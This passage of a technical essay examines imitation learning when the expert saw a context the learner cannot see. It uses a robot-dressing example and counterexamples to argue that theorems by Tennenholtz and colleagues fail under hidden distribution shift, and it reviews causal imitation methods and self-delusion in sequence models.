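Tennenholtz and colleagues also give a bound for rewards that depend only weakly on the context. They state that a policy in the ambiguity set loses at most 2ε if every reward lies within ε of some context-free reward. But their proof compares the imitator's value at deployment with the expert's value in the demonstrations, so it supports this bound only when the context frequencies are the same in both. Under a hidden shift, the loss can be twice as large. For instance, suppose actions A and B both give a reward of 0.55 in context 1, while A gives 0.45 and B gives 0.65 in context 2. These rewards are all within 0.05 of a context-free reward of 0.5 for A and 0.6 for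 B. An expert who chooses A in context 1 and B in context 2 is optimal. If nearly all episodes at deployment are in context 2, the swapped policy loses almost 0.2, or 4ε. The loss can't exceed 4ε when transitions and starting states are context-free.

### Which premises carry the argument

The relabelled explanation changes the context frequencies along with the policy, so it works only if the learner has no independent knowledge of the frequencies in the demonstrations. Suppose the four impairment groups need four different routines, and the learner knows that the expert treated the simulation's default population, with shares of 10%, 40%, 30% and 20%. Because the shares all differ, the learner can match each routine to its group by its share of the records. If the learner instead knows that the expert treated the altered population, where 70% of patients have a tremor and the other groups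 make up 10% each, it can identify only the routine for tremor, which leaves six ways to assign the other three. Partial knowledge, such as a limit on the size of the shift, can also help.

The learner's ignorance of the reward matters just as much. In a related result for causal models in general, Bareinboim and colleagues show that the observed data cannot uniquely determine a policy's expected reward when the reward function is unknown. In the example of the two caregivers, a learner that knew one of the proof's two reward functions was correct could find out which by bracing the arm of just one patient with a tremor and observing the reward. If it knew the reward function fully, it could find an optimal policy by practising at deployment and wouldn't need the demonstrations, though they might save time.

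The theorem assumes that transitions don't depend on the context, so they can't reveal it. In the dressing simulation, a tremor makes the patient's arm move sporadically, so the recorded arm positions may show which patients have one. The robot observes each patient's impairment at deployment, so it can learn what a tremor looks like there and then look for it in the records. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly apply when impairments affect how the arm moves.

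The relabelling argument still works when some contexts have different transitions, as long as the permutation only exchanges contexts with the same transitions. If tremor showed in the movements but limited movement and weakness looked alike, the learner could still confuse the latter two groups, which make up 70% of the patients the robot meets in the default population. If the learner swapped their routines and a wrong routine earned nothing, its value would be 0.3.

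Theorem 2 omits a premise about starting states, even though the model lets their distribution ν(s_0|x) depend on the context. The published proof doesn't need the premise because it has only one state, but the premise matters in larger tasks. Suppose patients with a tremor always begin with their arm on a cushion and all other patients begin with their arm at their side. The learner can observe this pattern at deployment and then see in the records what the caregiver did for each group, so the opposite caregiver no longer fits the records. In a task with many steps, the learner would need complete episodes, not just occupancies, to link starting positions to the caregiver's actions.

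A weaker link between impairment and starting position can be enough. If 60% of patients with a tremor and 40% of those with limited movement begin with the arm raised, then on a ward where a quarter have a tremor, 45% of sessions will start with the arm raised. On the opposite caregiver's ward, where three quarters have a tremor, it would be 55%. With enough records, the learner could infer from the starting positions how common each impairment was, which returns it to the case where the frequencies are known.

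### How matching can select the worst policy

So far, the learner has been unable to exclude the harmful policy. A learner that wrongly assumes there is no hidden shift can even rank that policy above a safe one. In the caregiving example, the caregiver pulls for limited movement and braces for tremor, and the records show 75% pulling. If the robot then works on a ward where 25% of patients have limited movement and 75% have a tremor, distribution matching still trains it to pull in 75% of sessions.

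| Policy at deployment | Share of sessions with pulling | Matches the records | Patients treated correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caregiver's own | 25% | no | 100% |
| Pull for limited movement and for two thirds of tremors | 75% | yes | 50% |
| Pull 75% of the time, whatever the impairment | 75% | yes | 37.5% |
| Opposite of the caregiver's | 75% | yes | 0% |

The caregiver's own policy does not match the records, and no policy that does is right more than half the time. The only deterministic policy that matches them is wrong for every patient, yet its training score would be perfect, because the score measures only how closely the robot's behaviour resembles the records.

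In 2021, Tennenholtz and colleagues observed this kind of failure in a simulated recommender system. They used RecSim (Ie, Hsu and colleagues, 2019), a platform for studying recommendations as a sequence of interactions. At the start of an episode, the simulator draws a user with features such as interests and a time budget. The recommender offers a short list of documents, called a "slate", and a choice model determines which one the user picks. The user's state then changes. Interest in a topic may grow or fade, and the remaining time shrinks.

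The experiment used slates of 10 documents, and 20 features describing each user served as the context. An optimal policy that could see all the features generated 100 expert trajectories, which were recorded without the features. The imitator could see the features at deployment but received no reward.

To control the shift, Tennenholtz and colleagues drew each feature from a Beta distribution, a family of distributions over the values from 0 to 1. For the expert's users, feature i, numbered from 0 to 19, followed Beta(α_i, 4) with

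α_i = 1.5 + (8.5/19) i

The features' averages therefore rise from about 0.27 for the first to 0.71 for the last. For the imitator's users, they used

α_i = (1 − β)(1.5 + (8.5/19) i) + β(10 − (8.5/19) i)

where β sets the strength of the shift. At β = 0 the two populations are the same. At β = 0.5 all features have the same average, about 0.59. At β = 1 the population is mirrored, so the first feature has the distribution that the last one had among the expert's users, and so on down the list.

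Without a shift, the imitator achieved an optimal score. Its performance fell as β increased, and at β = 1 it had learned a catastrophic policy that was optimal by the imitator's own measure. The results are averages over five runs with different random seeds.

The pattern agrees with the ward example, but it is evidence about only one method under a deliberately severe shift. Tennenholtz and colleagues replaced RecSim's uniform distribution with Beta distributions to test the limits of their theory, and they stress that neither choice is necessarily a realistic distribution of users. Ie and colleagues did not aim for full realism in RecSim or expect anyone to deploy policies learned in it, and they advise against using most of its ready-made environments as benchmarks.

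RecSim's design also doesn't guarantee the conditions of Theorem 2. The choice model can use all of a user's features, and the user's choice affects what happens next, so transitions can depend on the context. A user's recorded choices may then provide information about the missing features. The imitator's failure at β = 1 therefore doesn't prove that every learner with the same 100 trajectories would have failed.

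## When demonstrations do rule out the harmful policy

Theorem 2 covers the worst case for an imitator, where the context changes the rewards but not the transitions. A context that affects transitions shows up in the records, as a tremor does. When the context affects only rewards, the records contain no trace of it, but confusing two kinds of patient is harmful.

| | Rewards depend on the context | Context-free rewards |
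|---|---|---|
| Context-free transitions | No traces, and confusion can cost everything | The context makes no difference to the task |
| Transitions depend on the context | Traces, but confusion can be costly | Traces, and the same goal in every context |

Many tasks plausibly belong in the bottom right cell. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of drivers who have heard the weather forecast and slow down for ice that nobody can see. The ice changes how the car responds, but the driver's goal is the same as on a dry day. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) explicitly assumes that the hidden context affects only the dynamics and that all tasks share a goal, such as driving safely at a junction.

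### Traces in the transitions

Suppose that pulling the sleeve of a patient with a tremor makes the arm shake, and that bracing the arm prevents this. The caregiver pulls the sleeve only for patients with limited movement and braces the arm for patients with a tremor, so no arm shakes in the records. The records therefore rule out the opposite caregiver, who would have pulled the sleeve in every session with a tremor patient and made the arm shake each time. The robot can discover that pulling makes such a patient's arm shake by trying it at deployment. The argument works for any mix of patients on the caregiver's ward.

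The robot could not have reached this conclusion from the records alone. *Offline Meta Learning of Exploration* (2020) gives a sufficient condition for telling two environments apart from data. The condition holds if the environments respond differently to some action in some state and the policies that collected the data both have a chance of taking that action there. The caregiver never pulls for a tremor, so the condition is not met. An expert who adapts well to the context may avoid the actions that would reveal it.

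A model fitted to the caregiver's records would even predict that pulling never causes shaking. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* points out that the average transitions a learner can estimate from such data depend on what the expert did.

### Theorem 3 and its proof

Theorem 3 of Tennenholtz and colleagues covers the case where rewards are context-free and every context found at deployment occurs in the demonstrations. In that case, every policy in the ambiguity set of an optimal expert is optimal at deployment, even under a hidden shift, so a learner could pick any policy that matches the records.

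Write v_ρ(π) for the value of a policy when contexts have frequencies ρ. For a policy π_0 in the ambiguity set, the proof goes as follows:

1. When the reward is the same in every context, a policy's value depends only on its average occupancy, so v_{ρ_o}(π_0) = Σ_{s,a} d^{π_0}_{ρ_o}(s, a) r(s, a).
2. By the definition of the ambiguity set, this occupancy equals the expert's in the demonstrations. Therefore v_{ρ_o}(π_0) = v_{ρ_e}(π_E).
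3. The expert is optimal, so v_{ρ_e}(π_E) is the highest value that any policy can attain under ρ_e.
4. The proof concludes that π_0 is optimal under ρ_e.
5. A policy that is optimal under ρ_e must be optimal in each context that occurs there. Every deployment context does, so π_0 is also optimal under ρ_o.

Step 4 doesn't follow from the earlier ones. They show that π_0 earns a certain amount under the deployment frequencies, and that this amount is the maximum under the frequencies in the data. The maximum under the deployment frequencies may be higher.

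If there is no hidden shift, the two sets of frequencies are the same and the proof is sound. The result is still useful because, even without a shift, the reversed policy in the three-state example can match the records and earn nothing. Context-free rewards make that impossible. Some later work assumes from the start that there is no shift. For instance, *Sequential Decision Making with Expert Demonstrations under Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2024) draws the contexts of the demonstrations and of the learner's own tasks from a single distribution.

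### A counterexample under hidden shift

Theorem 3 is false as stated when there is a shift. Suppose a caregiver can choose between two routines, a and b, and the reward is 1 if the sleeve goes all the way on and 0.5 if it goes halfway. Routine a gets the sleeve all the way on in contexts 1 and 2. In context 3, the patient's arm is too stiff for either routine to get the sleeve past halfway.

| Context | Reward from a | Reward from b | Share of demonstrations | Share at deployment | Expert | Matching policy |
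|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 25% | 50% | a | a |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 25% | 40% | a | b |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 10% | b | b |

The reward depends only on where the sleeve ends up, so it is context-free. The expert is optimal, and all three contexts occur in the demonstrations. Half of the recorded sessions use routine a and end with the sleeve fully on, and the other half use routine b and end with it halfway on.

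At deployment, the policy in the last column produces the same two halves, so it belongs to the ambiguity set. Before discounting, it earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The expert's policy would earn 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, but it isn't in the set because it would get the sleeve fully on in 90% of sessions, and the sleeve went fully on in only 50% of the recorded sessions. The ambiguity set contains no other deterministic policy, so in this example every policy in it is suboptimal.

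The caregiver's ward had many patients with stiff arms, and the robot's ward has few. To reproduce the caregiver's average, the robot has to leave the sleeve halfway on for 40% of its patients, all of whom it could have dressed fully.

Step 2 of the proof survives: a matching policy earns at deployment what the expert earned in the demonstrations. Its loss compared with the best policy is therefore

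v_{ρ_o}(π_E) − v_{ρ_e}(π_E) = Σ_x [ρ_o(x) − ρ_e(x)] v\*(x)

where v\*(x) is the highest value attainable in context x. In the example this is 0.25 × 1 + 0.15 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The loss is zero if all contexts are equally easy for an optimal policy, whatever the shift. If deployment is harder than the demonstrations, no policy can earn as much as the expert did, so none matches exactly. Swapping the two columns of frequencies shows this. The caregiver would then have got the sleeve fully on in 90% of the recorded sessions, while the robot could manage at most 50%.

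A severe shift in how often each context occurs can make the loss almost total. Suppose the halfway result is worth 0 instead of 0.5, and the three contexts make up 0.5%, 0.5% and 99% of the demonstrations but 1%, 98% and 1% of deployment. The same policy still matches the records, but it earns 0.01 when the optimum is 0.99.

The records in this example do contain enough information to find the optimal policy, if the learner uses them to work out what the expert wanted. This approach is called inverse reinforcement learning. Assume the learner knows that the expert was optimal and that the reward is context-free:

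- In the records, routine a always gets the sleeve fully on. That happens only in contexts 1 and 2, so the expert must have used a in at least one of them.
- Contexts 1 and 2 respond identically to both routines. If a is best in one, it is best in the other.
- In context 3, routine a would have left the sleeve halfway on. The records contain no such session, so the expert used b there.

The policy a, a, b is therefore optimal under every reward that fits these assumptions, and the learner can find it without knowing how often each context occurs. Distribution matching misses this policy because it copies how often the expert achieved each result, which depends on the patients as well as the caregiver.

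In the abstract of their paper for ICLR 2022, a machine-learning conference, Tennenholtz and colleagues still reported possibility results under "arbitrary distribution shift" of the missing contexts. Theorem 3, as stated in the 2021 preprint, does not establish such a result.

Theorem 6, the earlier bound for nearly context-free rewards, has the same gap. Its general form lets the permitted difference ε(x) vary with the context and bounds the loss by the average of ε under ρ_o plus its average under ρ_e. Suppose there is no shift, 20% of patients have a tremor, and the reward differs by at most 0.2 for them and not at all for anyone else. Each average is then at most 0.04, so the loss is at most 0.08.

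Under a shift, doubling the bound is enough only if transitions are context-free. If transitions depend on the context, no multiple of ε bounds the loss, because the counterexample has a loss of 0.2 even though ε = 0. A correct bound adds the difference v_{ρ_o}(π_E) − v_{ρ_e}(π_E) to the two averages.

### Four rooms with different walls

Tennenholtz and colleagues illustrated Theorem 3 with a simulated maze of four rooms on a 15 × 15 grid. The agent moves left, right, up or down. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for hitting a mine, and either ends the episode. The state is the agent's position, and the context consists of the positions of the goal, the mine and the walls.

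An agent that saw the full context generated the demonstrations. The imitator could see the walls at deployment, but the demonstrations did not record them. It trained with an algorithm that searches for policies matching the demonstrations and pushes each new policy away from those already found. In one condition, the walls present during the demonstrations followed the same distribution as at deployment, and in the other their distribution was shifted. The distributions of the goal and the mine stayed the same. Averaged over five runs, the imitator performed about equally well in both conditions.

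Planning a route through the maze requires knowing where the walls are. Tennenholtz and colleagues explain that the imitator doesn't need this information in the records because it sees the walls when it acts.

The result is also compatible with the counterexample. A shift harms a matching policy only if it changes how well the expert can do on average, and moving a wall may only lengthen the route slightly. With γ = 0.95, a goal 14 steps away is worth about 0.49 and one 18 steps away about 0.40. If the shift changed the share of longer routes by 20 percentage points, the expert's average would change by about 0.02. A harder test would use demonstrations from mazes where walls often cut off the goal completely, then deploy the policy in mazes where they rarely do.

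The reward was also not context-free, because it depended on the positions of the goal and the mine. The experiment therefore supports a slightly different claim from Theorem 3, namely that a shift can be harmless when it affects only the part of the context that matters for transitions.

### When the shift is bounded

A learner that doesn't know the context frequencies in the demonstrations may still know roughly how far they can be from those at deployment. A hospital might be confident, for example, that tremor is not vastly more common on one ward than on another. Researchers in causal inference often reason this way about unrecorded influences, under the name of sensitivity analysis, and Tennenholtz and colleagues adapted the idea to imitation. Their bound uses odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. For some Γ ≥ 1 and each context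 x in the demonstrations,

1/Γ ≤ [ρ_o(x) / (1 − ρ_o(x))] / [ρ_e(x) / (1 − ρ_e(x))] ≤ Γ

Γ = 1 means no shift. If a context makes up 50% of the demonstrations and 60% of deployment, its odds rise from 1 to 1.5, so Γ must be at least 1.5.

Theorem 5 states that the expert's policy then belongs to the δ-ambiguity set with δ = Γ − 1. The odds bound keeps the ratio ρ_o(x)/ρ_e(x) between 1/Γ and Γ, so the shift cannot move any average occupancy by more than Γ − 1. (The definition of the set should allow a difference of exactly δ. Otherwise the set is empty when Γ = 1.)

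The theorem guarantees that a learner using this tolerance keeps the right policy, but the learner may also keep the harmful ones. In the three-state example, suppose context 1 makes up 50% of the demonstrations and 60% of deployment. With γ = 0.9, the demonstrations have an occupancy of 0.45 in each of B and C.

| Policy | Occupancy of B at deployment | Occupancy of C at deployment | Largest difference from the records |
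|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Reversed | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| Always go to B | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Always go to C | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

The tolerance is 0.5, so the demonstrations rule out none of the four deterministic policies. Once Γ is above 2, the tolerance is greater than 1 and the demonstrations cannot rule out any policy in any task. In the dressing simulation, the stronger shift described earlier reduces tremor from 60% of the expert's patients to 20% of the robot's, which requires Γ = 6 and a tolerance of 5.

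Part of this looseness is avoidable. Under the same odds bound, the contexts that become rarer together lose at most 1 − 1/Γ of all episodes. Since occupancies lie between 0 and 1, a tolerance of 1 − 1/Γ is enough. For Γ = 1.5, this tolerance is one third, which excludes "always go to B" and "always go to C".

A learner can do better still by applying the bound directly to the frequencies. If context 1 makes up 70% of deployment and Γ = 1.5, it made up between 60.9% and 77.8% of the demonstrations. The expert went to B in that share of episodes, whereas the reversed policy would have gone there in 22.2% to 39.1%. Records with 65% of episodes in B would therefore rule out the reversed policy. Neither tolerance, 0.5 or one third, would rule it out, because its occupancies differ from those in the records by only 0.315.

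With two contexts, the records rule out the reversed policy whenever Γ is smaller than the deployment odds of the more common context. Those odds are 2.33 when that context makes up 70% of episodes and 1.5 when it makes up 60%. For the shift from 50% to 60%, Γ equals the odds, and the evenly split records fit both policies.

### Reconstructing the context from an episode

If the learner could infer the unrecorded context of each demonstration episode, it could copy what the expert did in each context. Tennenholtz and colleagues outline a way to do this under a bounded shift. For any candidate policy, the learner can calculate how strongly an episode would indicate each context if it had occurred at deployment. Because the context frequencies in the demonstrations are not too different from those at deployment, an episode that would strongly indicate a context at deployment should also strongly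 indicate it in the demonstrations.

Their condition applies to every policy π in the enlarged ambiguity set and every episode τ that it could have produced in the demonstrations. For each such pair there must be a context x with

P^π_{ρ_o}(x|τ) ≥ min{(1 − η)(ρ_o(x) + Γ(1 − ρ_o(x))), 1}

They conclude that x is the context behind the recorded episode with probability at least 1 − η.

The derivation assumes that an episode is equally likely overall in the demonstrations and at deployment, which may not be true under a shift. As a result, the condition is sometimes slightly too weak. If ρ_o(x) = 0.9 and Γ = 1.5, a target of 80% certainty requires 84% at deployment, but this can correspond to only 77.8% in the demonstrations. In other cases the condition is too strict: with ρ_o(x) = 0.5 and a target of 95%, it requires complete certainty.

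Working with odds fixes both problems. With two contexts, the shift can change the odds in favour of one by at most a factor of Γ. Certainty of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so with Γ = 1.5 the learner needs 28.5 to 1 at deployment, or 96.6%. With more contexts the factor can be as large as Γ², which raises the requirement to 97.7%.

A more serious problem is that the condition allows x to depend on the policy. In the three-state example, an episode that ends in B must have come from context 1 if the expert's policy produced it, and from context 2 if the reversed policy did. Both policies satisfy the condition, but they imply different contexts for the same episode. Reconstruction works only if all the candidate policies imply the same context, and this requires evidence from how the environment responded.

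Vuorio and colleagues draw the same distinction between evidence from the dynamics and evidence from the expert's choices. The expert's choices are the stronger evidence when the expert is deterministic and the environment is noisy, or when the context always affects the expert's behaviour but affects transitions only in some states.

Demonstrations can provably be enough under strong assumptions. If there are infinitely many episodes of infinite length, and every state–action pair recurs in each episode, a learner can estimate the transitions and the expert's policy separately for each one. It can then tell which episodes came from an environment like its own. But a deterministic expert breaks the recurrence assumption because it always takes the same action in a given state.

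The dressing robot could also use a method that sorts episodes into unlabeled groups, such as Kausik and colleagues' method. It could then match each group to an impairment by comparing the group's transitions with those it observes for each impairment at deployment.

Real episodes may be too short to show which environment they came from. *RL for Latent MDPs* (2021) requires that episodes from different environments rarely look alike, whichever policy is running, and gives an episode length sufficient to ensure this. Apart from logarithmic terms, the length grows with the fourth power of 1/δ, where δ here measures how much the environments differ. Halving δ would make this length about 16 times as long, although the paper conjectures that this requirement can be loosened.

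For example, suppose a patient's arm shakes on 30% of pulls if the patient has a tremor and on 10% otherwise. Starting from even odds, it would typically take about 22 pulls to reach odds of 28.5 to 1 in favor of a tremor if the patient has one, and about 29 to reach the same odds against a tremor if the patient doesn't. A session with two or three pulls would do little to settle whether the patient has a tremor.

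Ruling out the opposite caregiver takes much less evidence than identifying each patient's impairment. About 10% of all recorded pulls will cause shaking if the caregiver pulls only for limited movement, compared with about 30% if the caregiver pulls only for tremor. With 400 pulls, collected over as many sessions as necessary, the estimated rate has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, so the learner could rule out the opposite caregiver without knowing the impairment of any patient in the records.

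## When the imitator never sees what the expert saw

In the example so far, the dressing robot can see each patient's impairment once it starts work, but many imitators never observe what the expert saw. If the robot's sensors track only the arm and the sleeve, the impairment is missing from both the records and everything the robot observes later.

*Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes*, by Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, gives a minimal example of how much reward an imitator can lose this way. Each episode is a single choice between action 0 and action 1. A hidden context is also 0 or 1, each half of the time. The reward is the exclusive or (XOR) of the two, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The expert sees the context, plays the opposite and always earns 1. Each action appears in half of the records, and an imitator that copies these frequencies perfectly earns 0.5 on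 average.

An expert who always played the context itself would leave the same record of actions and earn nothing.

| Policy | Uses the context | Plays action 1 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite of the context | yes | 50% | 1 |
| Same as the context | yes | 50% | 0 |
| Copy of the recorded frequencies | no | 50% | 0.5 |
| Always action 0 | no | never | 0.5 |
| Always action 1 | no | always | 0.5 |

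### Two different handicaps

The imitator in this example loses reward because it can't see the context that the expert's rule depends on. Knowing the reward function and the expert's exact rule wouldn't help, since every policy that ignores the context earns 0.5. The robot in the earlier sections, by contrast, could have treated every patient correctly, but the records didn't show which treatment belonged to which impairment.

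Not seeing the context also limits how much harm an imitator can do. A robot that mistakes each of two impairments for the other can be wrong for every patient, but only because it can tell the patients apart. In the XOR example, an imitator that cannot see the context cannot do worse than 0.5.

Not knowing the reward can still hurt a blind imitator, because its best policy may be one that the expert had no reason to demonstrate. Suppose half of the patients need pulling and half need bracing. The right routine earns a reward of 1, the wrong one earns 0, and a slow, gentle routine earns 0.8 with anyone. A caregiver who can see the impairment never needs the gentle routine, so it never appears in the records. A blind robot that copies the caregiver earns 0.5 on average, while the gentle routine would have earned it 0.8.

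### When the expert's performance is within reach

Sometimes an imitator can do as well as the expert without seeing everything the expert saw. In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020) used causal diagrams to work out when this is possible.

A causal diagram has a point for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. In the XOR example, arrows run from the context to the action, from the context to the reward, and from the action to the reward. When a blind imitator replaces the expert, the arrow from the context to the action disappears. The context is an "unobserved confounder" because it influences both the expert's action and the reward, but the imitator never sees it. It makes both actions look perfect in the records, since the expert took each one only when it was right.

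Zhang and colleagues' criterion is met when the imitator can observe a set of variables that accounts for every association between action and reward, apart from the action's own effects. To check a set, one deletes the arrows that leave the action in the causal diagram and tests whether action and reward are independent given the set in the diagram that remains. If some set passes, an imitator that copies the expert's action probabilities given those variables will get the same distribution of rewards as the expert, even without knowing the reward function. If no set passes, the diagram alone can't guarantee that any policy computed from the records will match the expert.

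Their main example uses drone recordings of highway traffic. The recordings show the speeds and positions of the cars, but not the tail light of the car in front, which the human driver watches. An imitator has to learn from these recordings when to accelerate. If the light also affects the reward, for example because accelerating towards a braking car is dangerous, it creates a link between action and reward that speeds and positions can't explain. In a version with binary variables, the driver gets a reward of 1 and a clone gets 0.5.

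Now suppose the driver reacts to the light, but the light affects the reward only through the driver's action. Speeds and positions then pass the test. The clone can't see the light, so it would still accelerate at different moments from the driver, but these differences would cancel out in the distribution of rewards.

Imitation can sometimes work even in a case that fails the test. Failing means only that the imitator does worse than the expert in some world with that diagram, and the recorded probabilities may rule that world out. Zhang and colleagues describe an expert who uses hidden information and succeeds 82% of the time. The action affects success only through an intermediate result, so the probabilities of actions, results and successes are enough to calculate that always taking action 0 would also succeed 82% of the time. When success isn't recorded, their algorithm looks for a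 recorded stand-in that carries the action's whole effect on success, then for a policy that gives the stand-in the same distribution as in the records.

### Bounds on rewards and transitions

Ruan and colleagues studied tasks with many steps. In their model, the environment draws a new value of the hidden variable at each step, and the imitator acts on the current state alone. They asked what a learner could guarantee if the records only narrowed the rewards and transitions to a range.

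Suppose that in state s the expert takes action x a fraction P(x|s) of the time and earns R̃(s, x) on average when it does. Let R(s, x) be the average reward for taking x there in every case. For the cases in which the expert took x, the average is R̃(s, x). In the other cases the expert did something else, and x might have earned anything from 0 to 1. Therefore

R̃(s, x)P(x|s) ≤ R(s, x) ≤ R̃(s, x)P(x|s) + 1 − P(x|s)

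In the XOR example, the expert takes each action half of the time and always earns 1, so the bounds are 0.5 and 1. The true value is 0.5, the worst that the records allow. The same reasoning bounds the transitions. If T̃(s, x, s′) is the recorded frequency of moving to s′ after the expert takes x, the probability for someone who always takes x satisfies

T̃(s, x, s′)P(x|s) ≤ T(s, x, s′) ≤ T̃(s, x, s′)P(x|s) + 1 − P(x|s)

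Their Theorem 1 applies when every combination of states, actions and rewards has a positive probability in the demonstrations. In that case, there is a decision process that fits the demonstrations but where every policy available to the imitator earns less than the expert from every state. No method can therefore guarantee expert performance from such demonstrations alone.

For a single step, the proof is short. In the worst case each action earns only its lower bound, so an imitator with policy π earns

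Σ_x R̃(s, x)P(x|s)π(x|s)

The expert's average is the same sum without the factor π(x|s), which is never above 1. For example, if a caregiver pulls in 75% of sessions, with an average reward of 0.8, and braces in the other 25%, with an average of 0.6, the caregiver's overall average is 0.75. In the worst case, an imitator that always pulls earns 0.6 and one that always braces earns 0.15, so no mixture of the two earns more than 0.6.

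The theorem proves that a bad case exists but doesn't show that bad cases are common. Ruan and colleagues also generated 1,000 random decision processes in which hidden variables affected both rewards and transitions, and the imitators did worse than the expert in all of them. The bounds tighten as the expert becomes more predictable. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, the two bounds for that action are equal and copying the expert is safe in that state.

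Ruan and colleagues then separate four cases. A reward is "identifiable" here if its average for a given state and action is the same whether the expert or someone else chose the action. The imitator still doesn't observe it.

| | Identifiable rewards | Non-identifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable transitions | Standard methods such as GAIL | CAIL-R |
| Non-identifiable transitions | CAIL-T | No guarantee possible |

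CAIL-R and CAIL-T are both versions of GAIL, which trains a policy against a classifier. CAIL-R handles hidden influences on the reward. It weights the imitator's side of the training objective by P(x|s), because an action's worst-case reward shrinks in proportion to how rarely the expert took it.

CAIL-T handles hidden influences on the transitions by training the policy in a pessimistic environment. After each action, the most valuable next states get the lowest probability that the bounds allow, and the least valuable state gets the rest. Suppose an action can lead to a state with value 0.8 or one with value 0.2. The expert takes this action half the time, and it then leads to the better state 80% of the time. The pessimistic probability of the better state is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which lowers the action's expected value from 0.68 to 0.44.

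Each algorithm computes the largest amount by which the imitator could fall short of the expert, and its guarantee holds only if that amount is zero or less. The XOR example belongs in the CAIL-R cell because it has no later states for the context to influence. Its computed shortfall is 0.5 if the true reward is among those the learner considers, and no algorithm could reduce it. In a longer task, the condition can hold only if the imitator makes up for not seeing what the expert saw by reaching well-rewarded states more often than the expert did.

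CAIL-R earned more reward than cloning and GAIL in a driving task where a hidden factor, such as a slippery road, affected the reward. CAIL-T also did better than both in simulations based on intensive-care records.

### Learning the context during an episode

When the hidden variable changes at every step, past steps give no information about its current value. But a patient's impairment lasts for the whole session, so a robot may be able to work it out by remembering how the arm responded to the robot's first movements. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies imitators that, for this reason, act on the whole history of an episode.

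Vuorio and colleagues use an example with five levers, one of which is right for the whole episode. The expert knows which one, and pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. After each pull, a signal is positive with probability 3/4 if the lever was right and 1/4 if it was wrong. The imitator sees the signals but is never told which lever is right.

A sensible imitator would start with a belief of 20% in each lever and update it from the signals. After a history of states and actions, its belief in context x is

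P(x | history) ∝ ρ(x) Π_t P(s_{t+1}|s_t, a_t, x)

It would then act as the expert would, averaged over these beliefs. As evidence accumulates over the episode, the starting belief ρ matters less and less, even if it is wrong for the deployment population.

Cloning the expert from whole histories leads to something else. In the demonstrations, the expert's pulls are themselves strong evidence about the right lever, and a model that predicts them well has to use that evidence. With unlimited data, its beliefs amount to

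P(x | history) ∝ ρ(x) Π_t P(s_{t+1}|s_t, a_t, x) π_E(a_t|s_t, x)

The extra factor is correct as long as the expert is pulling. Once the imitator takes over, its pulls depend on the right lever only through earlier signals, but the model still treats them as the choices of someone who knew. Suppose it picks a lever at random and gets a negative signal:

| | Before the pull | After, counting only the signal | After, counting its own pull as evidence |
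|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that this lever is right | 20% | 7.7% | 33.3% |
| Chance of pulling it again | 20% | 13.8% | 26.7% |

The cloned policy becomes more likely to pull the same lever even though the signal was bad. Each further failure doubles the odds of that lever against any other, because the pull multiplies those odds by 6 and the bad signal only divides them by 3.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this error a delusion. Their simplest case has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box, so every opened box in the demonstrations contains a prize. A model trained on them picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, when the true chance is one half. They describe the same error in language models. In an imagined conversation, a fast-food assistant guesses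 that cheeseburgers are on the menu, and its own guess then serves as evidence that they are.

The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, meaning choices that the hidden context did not cause. The factor π_E then drops out, and the model learns only from the effects of its actions. Ortega and colleagues stress that this requires knowing the causal structure. If choosing a box determined where the prize went, the choice would be evidence of its location.

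A delusion can fade, but with the five levers it tends to do so only if the signal is more reliable than the expert. The expert picks the right lever 6 times as often as any particular wrong one, while the signal is right only 3 times as often as it is wrong, so a firm wrong belief tends to persist. If the signal were right 90% of the time, or 9 times as often as it is wrong, the belief would tend to fade.

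Swamy and colleagues found such a threshold in simulations with five levers. They compared two idealised imitators that were given the expert's policy for each context. The imitators differed only in whether they counted their own actions as evidence. The one that didn't matched the expert after 2,000 steps whenever the signal carried any information. Small changes in the reliability of the expert or the signal could decide whether the other succeeded or failed. In one failing case, it repeated its first choice indefinitely and was right in a fifth of episodes, no better than chance.

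The problem also appeared in a simulated running task where the expert knew the target speed but the learner saw only whether it was running above or below it. Giving a cloning learner the last five steps of history lowered its average performance. The same history did no comparable harm to DAgger, a method in which the learner acts and the expert then supplies the right action for each situation the learner reached.

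Swamy and colleagues proved that methods that train on the learner's own behaviour, including DAgger and GAIL, can match the expert's average reward in the long run if the learner can eventually infer what it needs to know about the context from the history and can recover from its early mistakes. Their bound for cloning adds up all the errors since the start of the episode, and they proved that it cannot be improved in some tasks. Even the favourable result is of limited use to the dressing robot, because a session may end before the robot has identified the patient's impairment, and the robot can't undo an injury it causes while finding out.

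DAgger also needs an expert who is available during training. Vuorio and colleagues avoid this requirement by letting the imitator explore the environment first. A model trained on the exploration data learns to infer the context from how the environment responds. The model then estimates the context in each of the expert's recorded episodes, and the imitator learns what the expert did in each context. They prove that, under suitable assumptions, this method converges to the policy that treats its own actions as interventions.

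None of these methods can help if the environment responds identically in every context. Suppose the caregiver repeats the same routine at every step, pulling for the 75% of patients with limited movement and bracing for the 25% with a tremor, and the arm moves the same way in both groups. A clone without memory chooses afresh at each step and is right 62.5% of the time. A clone with memory picks a routine at the first step and repeats it, as the caregiver did. Its average is the same, but 62.5% of patients get the right routine at every step and the other 37.5% get the wrong one at every step.

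### Hidden factors that the expert didn't see either

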